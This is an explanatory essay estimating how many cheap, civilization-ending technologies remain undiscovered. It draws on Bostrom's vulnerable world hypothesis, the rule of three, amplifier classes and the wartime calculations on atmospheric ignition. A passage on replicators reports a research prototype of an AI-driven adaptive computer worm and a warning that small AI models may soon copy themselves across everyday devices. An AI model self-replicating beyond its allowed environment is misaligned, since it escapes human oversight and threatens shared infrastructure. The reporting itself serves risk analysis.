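# How Many Easy Catastrophic Technologies Remain Undiscovered?

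## What the question asks and what would count as a bound

An easy catastrophic technology is one that a small group could make and use cheaply and that could devastate civilization. No technology in use today clearly meets both conditions. Nuclear weapons are destructive enough, but only states have built them, and at great expense. It is hard to study whether future inventions will meet both conditions, because they don't exist yet. Philosophers, physicists and statisticians have still found ways to limit the answer. Most of these methods give an upper limit on a probability but don't show how far below it the true value lies.

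### The urn of inventions

In the best-known picture of the problem, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn (*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2019). Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls people have drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy. People cannot un-invent things, so no ball goes back into the urn.

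To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of fissile material, the rare fuel that sustains the reaction, and this is very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. In this "easy nukes" world, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining the danger, and explaining it would spread it. A government ban on nuclear physics would make every dismissed physicist wonder why, and some would work it out. Police could confiscate window panes, but not every shard of glass. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are lost and the survivors live under constant surveillance without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic version, society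 breaks down until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and electric current.

The story requires only a small number of murderous people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, which is more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. Perhaps none of them could end civilization alone, but a few hundred could if each destroyed one city, even without coordination.

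The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has by then sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the combined share of humanity that died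 in the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic.

In this scheme, how easy a technology must be to count as "easy" depends on how much damage it can do. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. That might not amount to a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably survive. The threshold would be met if the same team could spend the year making something that kills billions after a single release.

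Easy catastrophic technologies are only one kind of black ball in Bostrom's paper. He also includes weapons that reward whichever great power strikes first, profitable activities that each do slight damage but are ruinous in total, and experiments that accidentally cause disaster. So the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if there were no easy catastrophic technologies to discover. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says the available evidence doesn't justify confidence that it is false.

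The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom's urn treats invention as essentially random. He proposes that researchers map the tree of possible technologies, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares these researchers to a car mechanic, who cannot describe every part of a car but knows which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. But the mechanic learned this from other cars, and researchers have no other technology tree to learn from. The complaint about randomness is fair, and Bostrom partly concedes it by suggesting balls whose texture hints at their colour, elastic bands that drag one ball out after another, and a crowd of scuffling hands in place of a single one. If draws are linked and made by people who are looking for something, the simple statistics that suit independent random draws may not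 apply.

### Recipes for ruin and friendly worlds

The physicist Michael Nielsen came to the same worry after a career spent trying to speed up science. Nielsen (2023), in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a technology that threatens civilization and is trivial to make, perhaps for one person with the right knowledge. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, sets a much higher threshold of ending humanity or killing more than about 90 percent of it. A technology that killed a fifth of the world's people would meet Bostrom's threshold but not this one. Evidence that human extinction is hard to cause may therefore have very little bearing on how hard it is to cause devastation in Bostrom's sense.

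*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) also names an opposing view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, on which people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. This hypothesis and Bostrom's could both be false. If the chance of reaching such capabilities were 40 percent, Bostrom's would be false because, as he words it, continued development does lead to them, and Nielsen's would be false because 40 percent is far from extremely unlikely. By the time of *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen had come to think that "true or false?" was the wrong question. He now prefers "how vulnerable is the world?", and the answer changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable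 fraction of the world's resources. He thinks that in 2026 bioengineering plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources.

The answer can change even if the laws of physics do not, because it also depends on what else is in the world. Nielsen at first thought that the existence of recipes for ruin depended on physics and a civilization's level of technology, but then decided that this was too simple. Whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets, which are an accident of evolutionary history. Fire is dangerous, but a society can manage it with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building codes. It would be far worse with more oxygen in the air. Nielsen also imagines a planet with the same laws of physics as Earth, where the sand is a metal that can burn in the atmosphere's carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants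 would never have seen a fire and would have no reason to believe in one, but they could set the whole surface alight once they understood the chemistry. He has only roughly checked that the chemistry works, but his argument does not depend on those checks.

Therefore, no result about physics alone can settle how many easy catastrophic technologies there are, and any count must be for a particular date. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when somebody finds the easy method, and closes when protection becomes affordable or when people lose the ability to carry the method out.

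Nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way. An invention that wiped everyone out would be strong evidence against a friendly world, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable, and it would come too late to be useful. Nielsen thinks that knowledge of cases such as fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible.

### Four questions in one

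Much disagreement about black balls comes from people answering different questions. A device from Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, helps to pull them apart. Imagine an all-knowing oracle, and ask it for a simple recipe with which a bright teenager could destroy the world for $10,000, in a month, without arousing suspicion. Or ask for the minimum cost at which such a recipe exists, which turns a yes-or-no matter into a number. The oracle knows everything, so its answer concerns only what is possible. Whether anybody who is not an oracle could find the recipe is a separate matter, and Nielsen goes on to ask whether people could then get hold of it and whether anyone would use it. For weighing evidence, four questions are worth keeping apart:

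1. Is the technology physically possible?
2. Will a search reach it?
3. Is it cheap to copy once somebody knows how?
4. Do defences exist?

A recipe for ruin could be physically possible and still never be found. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with their complexity, and Nielsen concludes that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long and hard people look. He still thinks it very likely that recipes for ruin will be found if AI speeds up the search. That is a judgement about searching, and someone could reject it while sharing all his views on physics.

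The cost of copying a technology is separate from the cost of discovering it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. If it had found a way to make a bomb from glass and a battery, the second bomb would have cost almost nothing. Bombs stayed expensive because of the fissile material. Nielsen calculates that the energy itself would be surprisingly cheap at electricity prices. When Bostrom wrote, more than seventy years after Hiroshima, nine states had nuclear weapons and no other group was believed ever to have had one.

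Anyone can start a fire for pennies, and civilization survives because it spends heavily on protection. The United States alone was spending more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, according to a figure that Nielsen cites. There is no guarantee that an affordable defence exists for every attack. Where one does exist, it often needs the whole of society to act together, and institutions can take much longer to organize that defence than it took to invent the attack.

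For any single candidate technology the four questions form a chain:

P(devastation) ≤ P(possible) × P(found, if possible) × P(cheap to copy, if found) × P(no adequate defence, if cheap to copy)

The product is only an upper bound because somebody must also choose to use the technology. No factor can exceed 1, so an upper bound on any one factor is also an upper bound on the product. Showing that a reaction is physically impossible is therefore enough to rule it out, without knowing anything about terrorists or vaccines. But the bounds add up across candidates. If a million candidate technologies each have an upper bound of one in a million, the expected number of disasters could still be as high as one.

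### Bounds and estimates

A bound here is an upper limit on a probability or a number, while an estimate is a best guess at its actual value. The two can be very far apart. Medicine provides a clear example, because doctors often have to interpret a record in which nothing has gone wrong.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a rule for reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without the bad event, the chance of the event per trial is below about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The approximation is good for n above 30. If the chance per trial is p, the probability of no bad events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any larger p would make a record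 with no bad events less than 5 percent likely.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a contrast agent that radiologists have long used to make tissues show up on a scan. It causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8 percent, on the new agent's risk. This is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, but only because the sample is so small. The value that best fits the data alone is zero. If the doctors first assume that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and then update on the 167 patients, they estimate a risk of 0.022 percent, about one-eightieth of the bound.

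Treating an upper bound as a best estimate causes practical errors. Under drug regulators' guidance, companies use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The same mistake can also make a danger look less likely, because a bound is cautious only in the direction for which it was calculated. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound on the test's false-positive rate puts the chance that the baby is ill below 2 percent, while their best estimate of the rate puts it at about 5 percent.

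Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should be candid instead of conservative, and use everything they know to form an estimate. This is good advice for contrast agents, but it is harder to follow for black balls. With no bad events in the data, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption, and even the assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral give widely different answers. The radiologists could start from the old agent, but there is no comparable earlier urn for black balls. People have to rely on intuition instead, and Nielsen observes that intuitions about vulnerable worlds depend in considerable part on a person's professional training. A bound needs less of this kind of input, which is a good reason to look for bounds first, even loose ones.

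The rule of three requires two things besides independence. First, the trials must resemble the case of interest, so 167 healthy adults are weak evidence about a frail child, and a million harmless events of one kind put no limit on events of another. Second, any failure would have to have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any record with zero events how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. A surgeon who never checks on patients after they go home will miss later complications, and the record will look better than it should. It is especially risky to assume that this second condition holds for catastrophes, because a large enough one would kill the people who would have recorded it.

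Several kinds of evidence might meet these conditions. Physicists can calculate whether a feared reaction could sustain itself. Cosmic rays have been colliding with planets and stars for billions of years at energies beyond those of any accelerator, and living things have spent billions of years copying themselves in competition with one another. Laboratory search experiments give some idea of how often blind trial finds a rare target and how much understanding improves the odds. Our failure to detect other civilizations may tell us a little about how they fared. The record of past inventions is the nearest thing to a list of the technologies already discovered, and the economics of research bears on what the next ones will cost. AI may change the speed and direction of the search, and therefore how far any record of the past still applies.

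## How a cheap input can cause civilization-scale harm

In his question to the oracle, Nielsen set a budget of $10,000 for destroying the world. At a wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that buys 200,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about a sixth of the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 percent of the world's population, is about 1.2 billion people. Divided among them, the electricity comes to 600 joules each, enough to lift an adult one metre off the ground.

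A poison can kill with very little energy, but it has to reach every victim, and $10,000 spread over 1.2 billion people leaves less than a thousandth of a cent per person to make and deliver it. If harm grows only in proportion to what a group puts in, a cheap device cannot plausibly devastate a civilization. It needs an amplifier, a process that turns a small input into a far larger effect, with someone or something else supplying the difference. This argument rests on budgets, not a law of physics, but it would still hold if the budget were a thousand times bigger.

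Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg reach the same conclusion in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* by asking how a catastrophe becomes global despite efforts to stop it. Either the damage is already huge when anyone can first react, as with an asteroid strike, or it grows by a large factor afterwards. They call growth in a few big jumps "leverage" and growth in many moderate steps a "cascade". In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues likewise treat the means of global spread as one of three basic features of any global catastrophe scenario, along with the critical system damaged and the failure of prevention.

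### The arithmetic of doubling

Many amplifiers work by copying whatever started them. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that each copy produces, so one original has on average Rⁿ descendants in the nth generation. If R is below 1, the line of copies dies out, and the average total, counting the original, is 1/(1 − R). That is 10 copies at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. At R = 1.1, a line that survives its first few generations reaches a billion copies in about 217 more, if nothing lowers R. A small change in R near 1 can therefore matter more than the amount of money spent at the start.

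With R = 2, and each generation replacing the last, the number doubles every generation. Going from one copy to a billion takes 30 doublings, since 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824. How long that takes depends on the doubling time. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports doubling times for two computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The Sapphire worm of January 2003 at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for the Code Red worm of 2001.

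| Doubling time | From 1 to 1,000 copies (10 doublings) | From 1 to 1 billion copies (30 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 1 minute 25 seconds | 4 minutes 15 seconds |
| 37 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes | 18 hours 30 minutes |

An attacker who releases a thousand copies instead of one skips only the first ten of the 30 doublings. Starting resources therefore hardly matter, which makes replication worrying in the hands of a small group. Most of the growth also comes very late. After 20 doublings there are only about a million copies, 0.1% of the final number. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore expect an early response to an exponential cascade to be much more effective than a late one.

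Neither worm came near a billion copies, because neither had a billion machines to infect. Code Red infected more than 359,000 and Sapphire at least 75,000. Pure doubling would have taken Sapphire to 75,000 in about 2 minutes 20 seconds. Growth slowed before then, and Moore and colleagues say only that the worm had infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A worm that picks its targets at random wastes more and more attempts on machines that are already infected or immune, so its growth follows a logistic curve:

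dI/dt = kI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number that can be infected, and k is the initial growth rate. While I is small the curve is almost exponential, and it flattens as I approaches N. Sapphire slowed even earlier than this curve predicts because its own traffic clogged the networks it was spreading through. The doubling calculation gives the time for unobstructed growth, and real growth usually takes longer.

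### Nuclear chain reactions and the price of energy

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and these can split further nuclei. The reaction grows if more than one neutron from each fission, on average, goes on to cause another. Neutrons that escape or get absorbed do not count, so a small or dilute lump of material stays below the threshold. The energy was in the nuclei long before anyone dug them up. In a bomb, the reaction ends when the heat blows the fuel apart, and it does not spread beyond the fuel that the makers assembled. (The fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere was a fear that it would.)

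A kilotonne is a little over 4 trillion joules, or roughly a million kilowatt-hours. Nielsen calculates that this much electricity would cost about $50,000 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, about 15 kilotonnes, would cost about $750,000. Mass-produced warheads are cheaper still, and Nielsen puts one American type at about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. A warhead can cost less than the equivalent electricity because the energy is already stored in the nuclei, and its makers pay only to release it.

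The $8,000 is a rough estimate based on a page by the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. Brookings' *What Nuclear Weapons Delivery Systems Really Cost* gives about $4.9 million per bomb in 1996 dollars, an average based on total Cold War spending, since the actual costs are classified. The average covers three types of bomb, but Nielsen divides it by the yield of the largest, up to 1.2 megatonnes. The average includes research, testing and production but leaves out construction and staff, which are large costs. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2026), the warheads that the United States now plans will cost $70 billion to acquire, before the "enormous expense" of building the infrastructure to support them. So $8,000 per kilotonne is a price for a state that already has a weapons industry, and no small group could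 get that price.

Even if the figure were ten times too low, the barrier to private nuclear weapons would still be fissile material rather than energy. Governments control the distribution of this material under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Control is feasible because every bomb needs the same scarce material, and an explosion uses it up without making more. A bomb amplifies one neutron enormously, but its makers still have to supply all the fuel, so destroying a hundred cities would take about a hundred bombs. An amplifier that could get its fuel from its surroundings would be much harder to control in this way.

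### Replicators

Living things take energy and materials from their food or hosts, so whoever releases the first copy of an organism doesn't have to supply the resources for the rest. The organism spreads if each copy leaves more than one successor on average. Predators, immunity, or a shortage of hosts or food usually stop it. Physics also limits how fast replicators can grow without overheating their surroundings. In the simplest model of an epidemic, R, the average number of people each case infects, falls as the disease spreads because fewer people remain to catch it. If each case would infect two others in a population with no immunity, the number of active cases stops growing once half the population is no longer susceptible. Many more people may still catch the disease before it dies out, and changes in behaviour can stop it sooner.

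These brakes don't guarantee that the damage stays small. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that something like "grey goo", an imagined swarm of self-copying machines that consumes everything, has already happened at least twice on Earth: at the origin of life, and in the great oxygenation event, when microbes filled the air with oxygen. Replicators can evidently remake a whole planet, although neither case suggests they can do it quickly.

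For software, the surroundings are other people's computers, which supply the electricity and processing. A worm normally depends on one particular flaw, and repairing that flaw is enough to stop it. The WannaCry worm of 2017 disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries through a single vulnerability, according to cleverhans, the website of a computer security laboratory. But a repair works only if people install it. Microsoft had released one for Sapphire's flaw about six months before the outbreak. Many network operators began to block Sapphire's traffic within an hour of its release, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

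In June 2026 the same laboratory showed that a worm need not depend on one flaw. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine it meets. The worm runs the model on machines it has already taken over, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing. Separate attacks raise N in the logistic equation, because a machine no longer has to share a flaw with the previous one to be vulnerable. The researchers ran the worm only on an isolated test network, so its growth rate on the open internet is unknown. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026), David Lie, a Toronto professor who knows the work but did not take part in it, says that AI can also help to find and repair the same weaknesses. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy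 themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading by themselves across devices such as smart TVs and ovens.

A replicator can also come back after it seems to have gone, because one stored copy can restart it. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a worm that spreads through npm, a public library of reusable code. A security company found a known version of the worm in four newly published packages after 111 days without a sighting.

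### Energy already in the surroundings

A match supplies almost none of the energy of a forest fire. Nearly all of it comes from the wood, where trees stored energy from sunlight over decades. About 230 tonnes of dry wood hold as much chemical energy as a kilotonne explosion releases. The fire grows if each burning patch ignites more than one neighbouring patch before its heat escapes. Damp, lack of oxygen and gaps in the fuel normally stop it. Fire also cannot spread through most of the rock and water at the Earth's surface, because they combined with oxygen long ago.

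The danger comes from materials that could release energy but are prevented from doing so by a barrier. On Nielsen's imaginary planet of metal sand, the barrier is a thin inert coating on every grain that formed when the air held a little oxygen. Nothing has ignited the sand so far, but a spark hot enough to get through the coating would start a fire that takes its oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the air.

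This class has no scarce input comparable to fissile material that a government could lock up. Once a reaction can feed on something common, safety depends entirely on whether the growth condition is met.

### Unstable systems and shared dependence

A small push can release a large force when a system is already close to its limit, as when a skier sets off an avalanche. The energy comes from the system itself. For the change to keep growing, each unit of change has to cause more than one further unit, much as with replicators. If each unit causes only a fraction g of another, the total change settles at 1/(1 − g) times the original push. Friction and other restoring forces normally keep g below 1. Natural systems also receive small knocks all the time, so a system that a small knock could tip is unlikely to stay in that state for long.

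People deliberately keep some systems in a state where a small trigger can have a huge effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think such leverage is more common in technological and social systems than in nature, because people designed many of these systems to concentrate power or control. Their clearest example is nuclear war, where a few individuals or a faulty warning system could set off a chain of command that controls an arsenal. Bostrom cites a count of 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War. Triggering a launch might cost very little, but states have paid for the weapons and the systems that launch them. The Arms Control Association estimates that American nuclear forces alone will cost at least $1.7 trillion in the foreseeable future. The main safeguards are procedures for checking an alarm before anyone acts on it, which a small group would have to defeat.

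Shared dependence can multiply harm without any stored energy. If a billion people rely on one network or supply, breaking it harms all of them, so the multiplier is the number of dependents. Harm on this scale requires that users have no substitute and that the outage outlasts their stocks. The harm can spread further if each failed part overloads more than one other. In a small-scale example, Sapphire carried no destructive instructions and only filled networks with traffic, yet it led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and interference with elections. The laboratory behind the AI worm lists drinking water, food, energy, finance and health care among the systems that now depend on networked computers.

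Spare capacity, stockpiles, variety and repair normally limit the damage. Repair matters most for Bostrom's economic threshold, which requires a slump lasting more than a decade. A failure that engineers can fix in a month would not meet it unless the deaths or damage in that month made recovery impossible. Some precautions are very simple. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

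### Does a short list of amplifiers mean few dangers?

All this suggests a reassuring argument that easy catastrophic technologies should be few. A cheap device can devastate civilization only through an amplifier, and the known amplifiers fit into about five classes. Each class can grow only under a condition that is hard to meet, and familiar factors slow or stop that growth.

One weakness is that a few classes can have very many members. Self-replication alone covers every possible organism and every possible computer worm. The number of classes also depends on who does the sorting. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use two classes, leverage and cascade, to cover much the same ground, and someone could put everything into a single class, "positive feedback", without making the world any safer.

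A more serious weakness is that the list contains only what people have discovered. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed by this remark and had his idea of a chain reaction on the walk that followed, but he knew of no nucleus that would sustain an explosive one. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission only in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later. A careful physicist who listed the known amplifiers in 1937 would have included fire, explosives and epidemics, but not the fission chain reaction that powers an atomic bomb.

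Expertise in known amplifiers did not help Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff of the American armed forces, foresee the atomic bomb. He predicted that it would never go off and said that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Nielsen considers Leahy technically competent, since he had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. To someone who doesn't know about fission, it sounds absurd that bringing two inert lumps of material together could destroy a city. Nielsen thinks that fire must have been just as surprising to the first people who saw it.

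The list also grows when people build new environments. Computer worms could not exist before there were computers to infect, even if people already understood replication.

Even if nothing as powerful as fission has been discovered since 1938, that record is too short to show that such discoveries are very rare. If we treat each of the 88 years since then as an independent trial, the rule of three puts the chance of such a discovery below about 3.4 percent a year. A rate that high would still give about an 80 percent chance of at least one over the next fifty years. The true rate may be far lower, but starting the count just after a discovery makes such discoveries look rarer than they would if the count included it.

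Fission was a new and enormously powerful amplifier, but it did not lead to an easy catastrophic technology, because its growth condition requires a material that is very hard to make. So an unknown amplifier is not necessarily an unknown black ball. It would also have to be cheap to start, able to grow in the surroundings people live in, and faster than whatever normally stops it. One case cannot show how often a new amplifier would meet all these conditions, and we cannot use the number of known amplifiers to bound the number of easy catastrophic technologies. Growth conditions are more useful because, although nobody can list every reaction that might exist, physicists can often calculate whether a particular feared reaction would gain or lose energy as it spread.

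## Ruling out a catastrophe by calculation

At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the surrounding air enough to make nuclei of nitrogen, the main ingredient of air, fuse. Fusion, the merging of light nuclei, can release energy. If fusion in each patch of air heated the next patch enough to start fusion there too, the reaction would spread around the planet.

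Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed further experiments. Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, was much less worried. In a 1982 interview that Philip Ball quotes in Nautilus, Bethe said "I didn't believe it from the first minute" and described finding unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. The physicists had ruled out the danger to their own satisfaction before the first bomb test in July 1945. The best-known written version of the argument is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller produced in 1946, so it may differ in detail from the wartime calculations.

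### Energy gained and energy lost

A patch of air can pass the reaction on only if fusion heats it faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained from fusion per second

If the ratio is above 1, the patch cools and the reaction dies out. They calculated both rates over a wide range of temperatures, so the answer did not depend on knowing exactly how hot a bomb would make the air.

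Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed. In 1946 nobody had measured how often such collisions lead to fusion, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every collision that was hard enough caused fusion, and that each fusion released as much energy as a high-yield reaction.

Energy is lost mainly through electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the neighboring air.

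The losses were larger than the gains at every temperature, but the margin narrowed as the air got hotter. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which the physicists found disquieting. Wiescher and Langanke say that explosions heat the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times less.

The heated region would also have to be very large. The fast particles that fusion produces travel about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller fireball would lose the energy it needs to sustain the reaction. A sphere of that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating the nuclei alone to 100 billion degrees would take roughly 20,000 megatons, about 400 times the energy of the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, the largest bomb ever exploded. In a fireball that big, the escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more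 of their energy. Given this extra loss, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller judged a chain reaction in air impossible.

They still saw a "distant probability" that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way than the one they had analysed. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination, a danger to which the safety factor does not apply.

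In the 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and similar nuclei. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. They found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed, so the safety margin was wider than the report had calculated.

Hydrogen in the oceans was a separate worry. Bethe (2020), an older article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reissued, explains why ordinary hydrogen burns so slowly. Even at 20 million degrees, a star would need several billion years to use up its hydrogen, which is at least 10¹⁷ times too slow for an explosion.

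In 1979 physicists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory examined what a planet would need for a nuclear detonation to spread through its air or water. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, they considered burning gas that is much hotter than the radiation passing through it, and gas at a similar temperature to the radiation. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances. An ocean with twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the real one might burn, but igniting it would take an explosion of 20 million megatons.

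### Three in a million

The public learned of the fear in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower.

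It is hard to see what calculation could have produced Compton's figure. The 1946 report compares two rates of energy flow, and a safety factor of 1.6 is not a probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the report from which a probability could be derived. In 2000 Kent, a Cambridge physicist, asked Bethe about this, and Bethe replied through a colleague, Kurt Gottfried. Bethe considered the analysis definitive and did not think it allowed any meaningful statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Bethe had written in the *Bulletin* in the 1970s that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible.

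Compton may never have given Buck the figure. Ball points out that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he would have had every reason to correct such a damaging mistake and apparently never did.

Either way, people still cite the number despite the doubts about it. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) describes how the computer scientist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to do a similar calculation of the chance that their systems will escape human control. There is no sign that Compton had a method for them to follow.

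### When good physicists leave something out

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosive yield of about 6 megatons, but the yield was 15. They had expected one form of lithium in the fuel to add little energy, but it supplied a large part of the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

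*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Castle Bravo as an example of how a scientific argument can fail even when the stakes are high and experts make it. The designers, who were from Los Alamos, understood the underlying theory, but their model left out an important reaction.

The same kind of mistake would have done less damage to the ignition argument. The bomb designers were making a best estimate, which an overlooked reaction could easily make too low, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating something closer to an upper bound. They had already counted every hard collision between nitrogen nuclei as a fusion, so an overlooked result of those collisions would probably have made little difference. To be dangerously wrong, they would have had to overestimate the losses or miss a different way for air to burn, and overestimating nitrogen fusion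 gave no protection against a reaction they hadn't considered.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turn this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. That is the only one of these probabilities that a safety calculation provides. To get the overall risk, someone also has to judge how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe would be if it were.

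Suppose a careful report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that such reports have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if this one did. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the physics until the report's figure fell to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. A proof that the catastrophe was impossible would hardly change it either, unless the proof also made a flaw less likely or less dangerous.

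Bethe was talking about what nitrogen can do, so he could be right that ignition is not a matter of probabilities. Someone reading the argument in 1945 could still reasonably put a probability on it, because the physicists might have made a mistake.

One objection is that a flawed argument might have overstated the risk rather than understated it. Bomb physicists made errors in both directions. Five weeks after Castle Bravo, another bomb in the same series produced 0.11 megatons instead of the expected 1. But Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more.

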